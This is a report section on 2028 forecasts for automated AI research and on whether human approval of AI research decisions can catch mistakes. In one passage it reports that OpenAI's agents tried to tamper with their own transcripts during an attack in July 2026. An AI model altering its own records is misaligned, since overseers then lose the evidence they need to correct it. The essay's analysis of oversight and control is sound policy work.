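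### An extrapolation, a target and some forecasts

Several published dates for automated research fall close together in 2028, but they refer to different milestones and have different kinds of support.

Chan and colleagues write that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations extend METR's trend since 2024, in which time horizons double about every three months. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, two years of growth at that rate would give a horizon of about 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work. A doubling every 131 days would still give about 760 hours, or more than four months, but the older pace of one doubling every seven months would give only about one month. All three figures, however, are for a 50% chance of success on tasks like METR's.

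OpenAI's date, March 2028, is a target. Sam Altman called it "plausible" when he announced it in October 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes the goal as an AI that handles entire research projects by itself. Fortune (2026) adds that it could set its own research questions, and OpenAI says that it would work under human supervision. A system could fit all three descriptions and still leave people as the limit if supervising it took enough of their time. OpenAI met its research-intern target by its own measurements, which is a modest reason to take the 2028 target seriously.

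AI Futures Project forecasts two separate milestones. An automated coder is an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is more than AI research requires. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

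The group's August update relies less on time horizons, because it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. The group prefers a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's engineers. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today and at 20 for an automated coder, and expects uplift minus one to double every five months. It would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If uplift today were only 1.04, which he regards as roughly a lower bound, the date would be spring 2030.

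| Source | Kind of claim | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Extrapolation | AI does months-long research projects | Mid-2028 |
| OpenAI | Target | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Forecast from April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | Forecast from August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

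Brendan Halstead is much less confident in his forecast than its round dates suggest. He gives a 40% chance that even the automated coder arrives after January 2030. He lowered the model's probabilities partly because AI's weaknesses in alignment and reasoning about evidence could become the bottleneck.

The human limit matters most in the period between the two milestones, when a lab could do without its engineers but not without the people who direct research. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead sets a minimum of six months for this gap, to account for steps that have to happen one after another. He also sets a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, each equally likely, because AI may speed up hardware production too. The group's model now includes the training run that a lab needs before some software improvements take effect, which makes very short gaps less likely.

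The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 disagreed about what has to happen during this period. Most of those at frontier labs saw a fairly clear path of incremental improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would need new concepts. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them thought having them would be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will change the field.

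A researcher at a frontier lab thought the limit could end quite suddenly. In this researcher's view, human time is now a key constraint on progress but will "drop out" once models can judge and rank their own answers well enough. These disagreements help explain why two people can accept the same trend in coding but expect the human limit to last for very different lengths of time.

### If people stay in charge by choice

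All of AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible. But labs, auditors or governments could require a person to make certain research decisions, and human hours could then limit progress long after AI can make those decisions itself.

At OpenAI, people still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company says whether to pursue rapid self-improvement at all should depend on preserving human control and on democratic choices. A consensus statement from Beijing that Field and colleagues quote goes further: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring safety measures or wider consultation before a lab continues, capping capability gains in a given period, and having independent evaluators test AI systems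 before a lab uses them internally.

The main argument for such rules is that people who leave the research process lose the chance to notice problems, and eventually the expertise to fix them. A flawed AI system could pass its flaws on to the systems it helps build. Using AI to oversee AI isn't yet reliable, and Chan and colleagues note that recent systems have become harder to oversee. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which are among the records an overseer would need.

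The delay that human approval adds to research depends mostly on which decisions need it. Suppose a lab has 50 people qualified to approve experiments, each with six hours a day to do so, and each approval takes half an hour. Together they can approve 600 experiments a day. If agents propose 6,000 a day and every experiment needs approval, nine tenths of them are left waiting. If only the riskiest 1% need approval, the work takes 30 of the 300 available hours.

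A fixed delay takes up a larger share of a lab's time as other work gets faster. A lab that adds a week of human review to every 90-day training run loses about 26 days a year. If better methods cut the run to 14 days, the same week takes up a third of the lab's time, or about four months a year. A rival would then gain much more by skipping the review. The pressure to drop human approval is therefore likely to be strongest when research is moving fastest, which is also when there is least time to correct a mistake. If AI had become better than people at these decisions, human approval could also lead to worse choices.

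Laws that bind every lab would reduce this pressure, but they have to be specific enough to enforce. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees doubted that they could be. One called it a "nightmare" to verify that companies were following such rules, and another said that the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it is connected to the danger it is meant to prevent. Several preferred compulsory reporting over fixed limits. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of verifying agreements, and warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

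A rule that covers only some research may mostly shift work to research it doesn't cover. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early signs of dangerous cyber capabilities. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the computing this freed. The restriction may well have done what OpenAI wanted, since the concern was about Astra, but it barely reduced total training.

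If the aim is to slow AI progress as a whole, Tadepalli's model suggests limiting efficiency instead. At the baseline, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% is enough to prevent self-sustaining acceleration, while the capability returns would have to fall by about 70% to affect the long-run pace at all. Permanently reserving some tasks for people would eventually slow that pace too, but perhaps only after a long period of rapid progress. Human approval is therefore easier to defend as a way to catch mistakes than as a way to slow progress.

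Human approval catches mistakes only if the people giving it understand the work, which may get harder as they do less research themselves. Outside auditors could check the work, and Chan and colleagues suggest placing them inside some companies. But auditors who can assess frontier research would probably come from the same small group of people that the labs are trying to hire.
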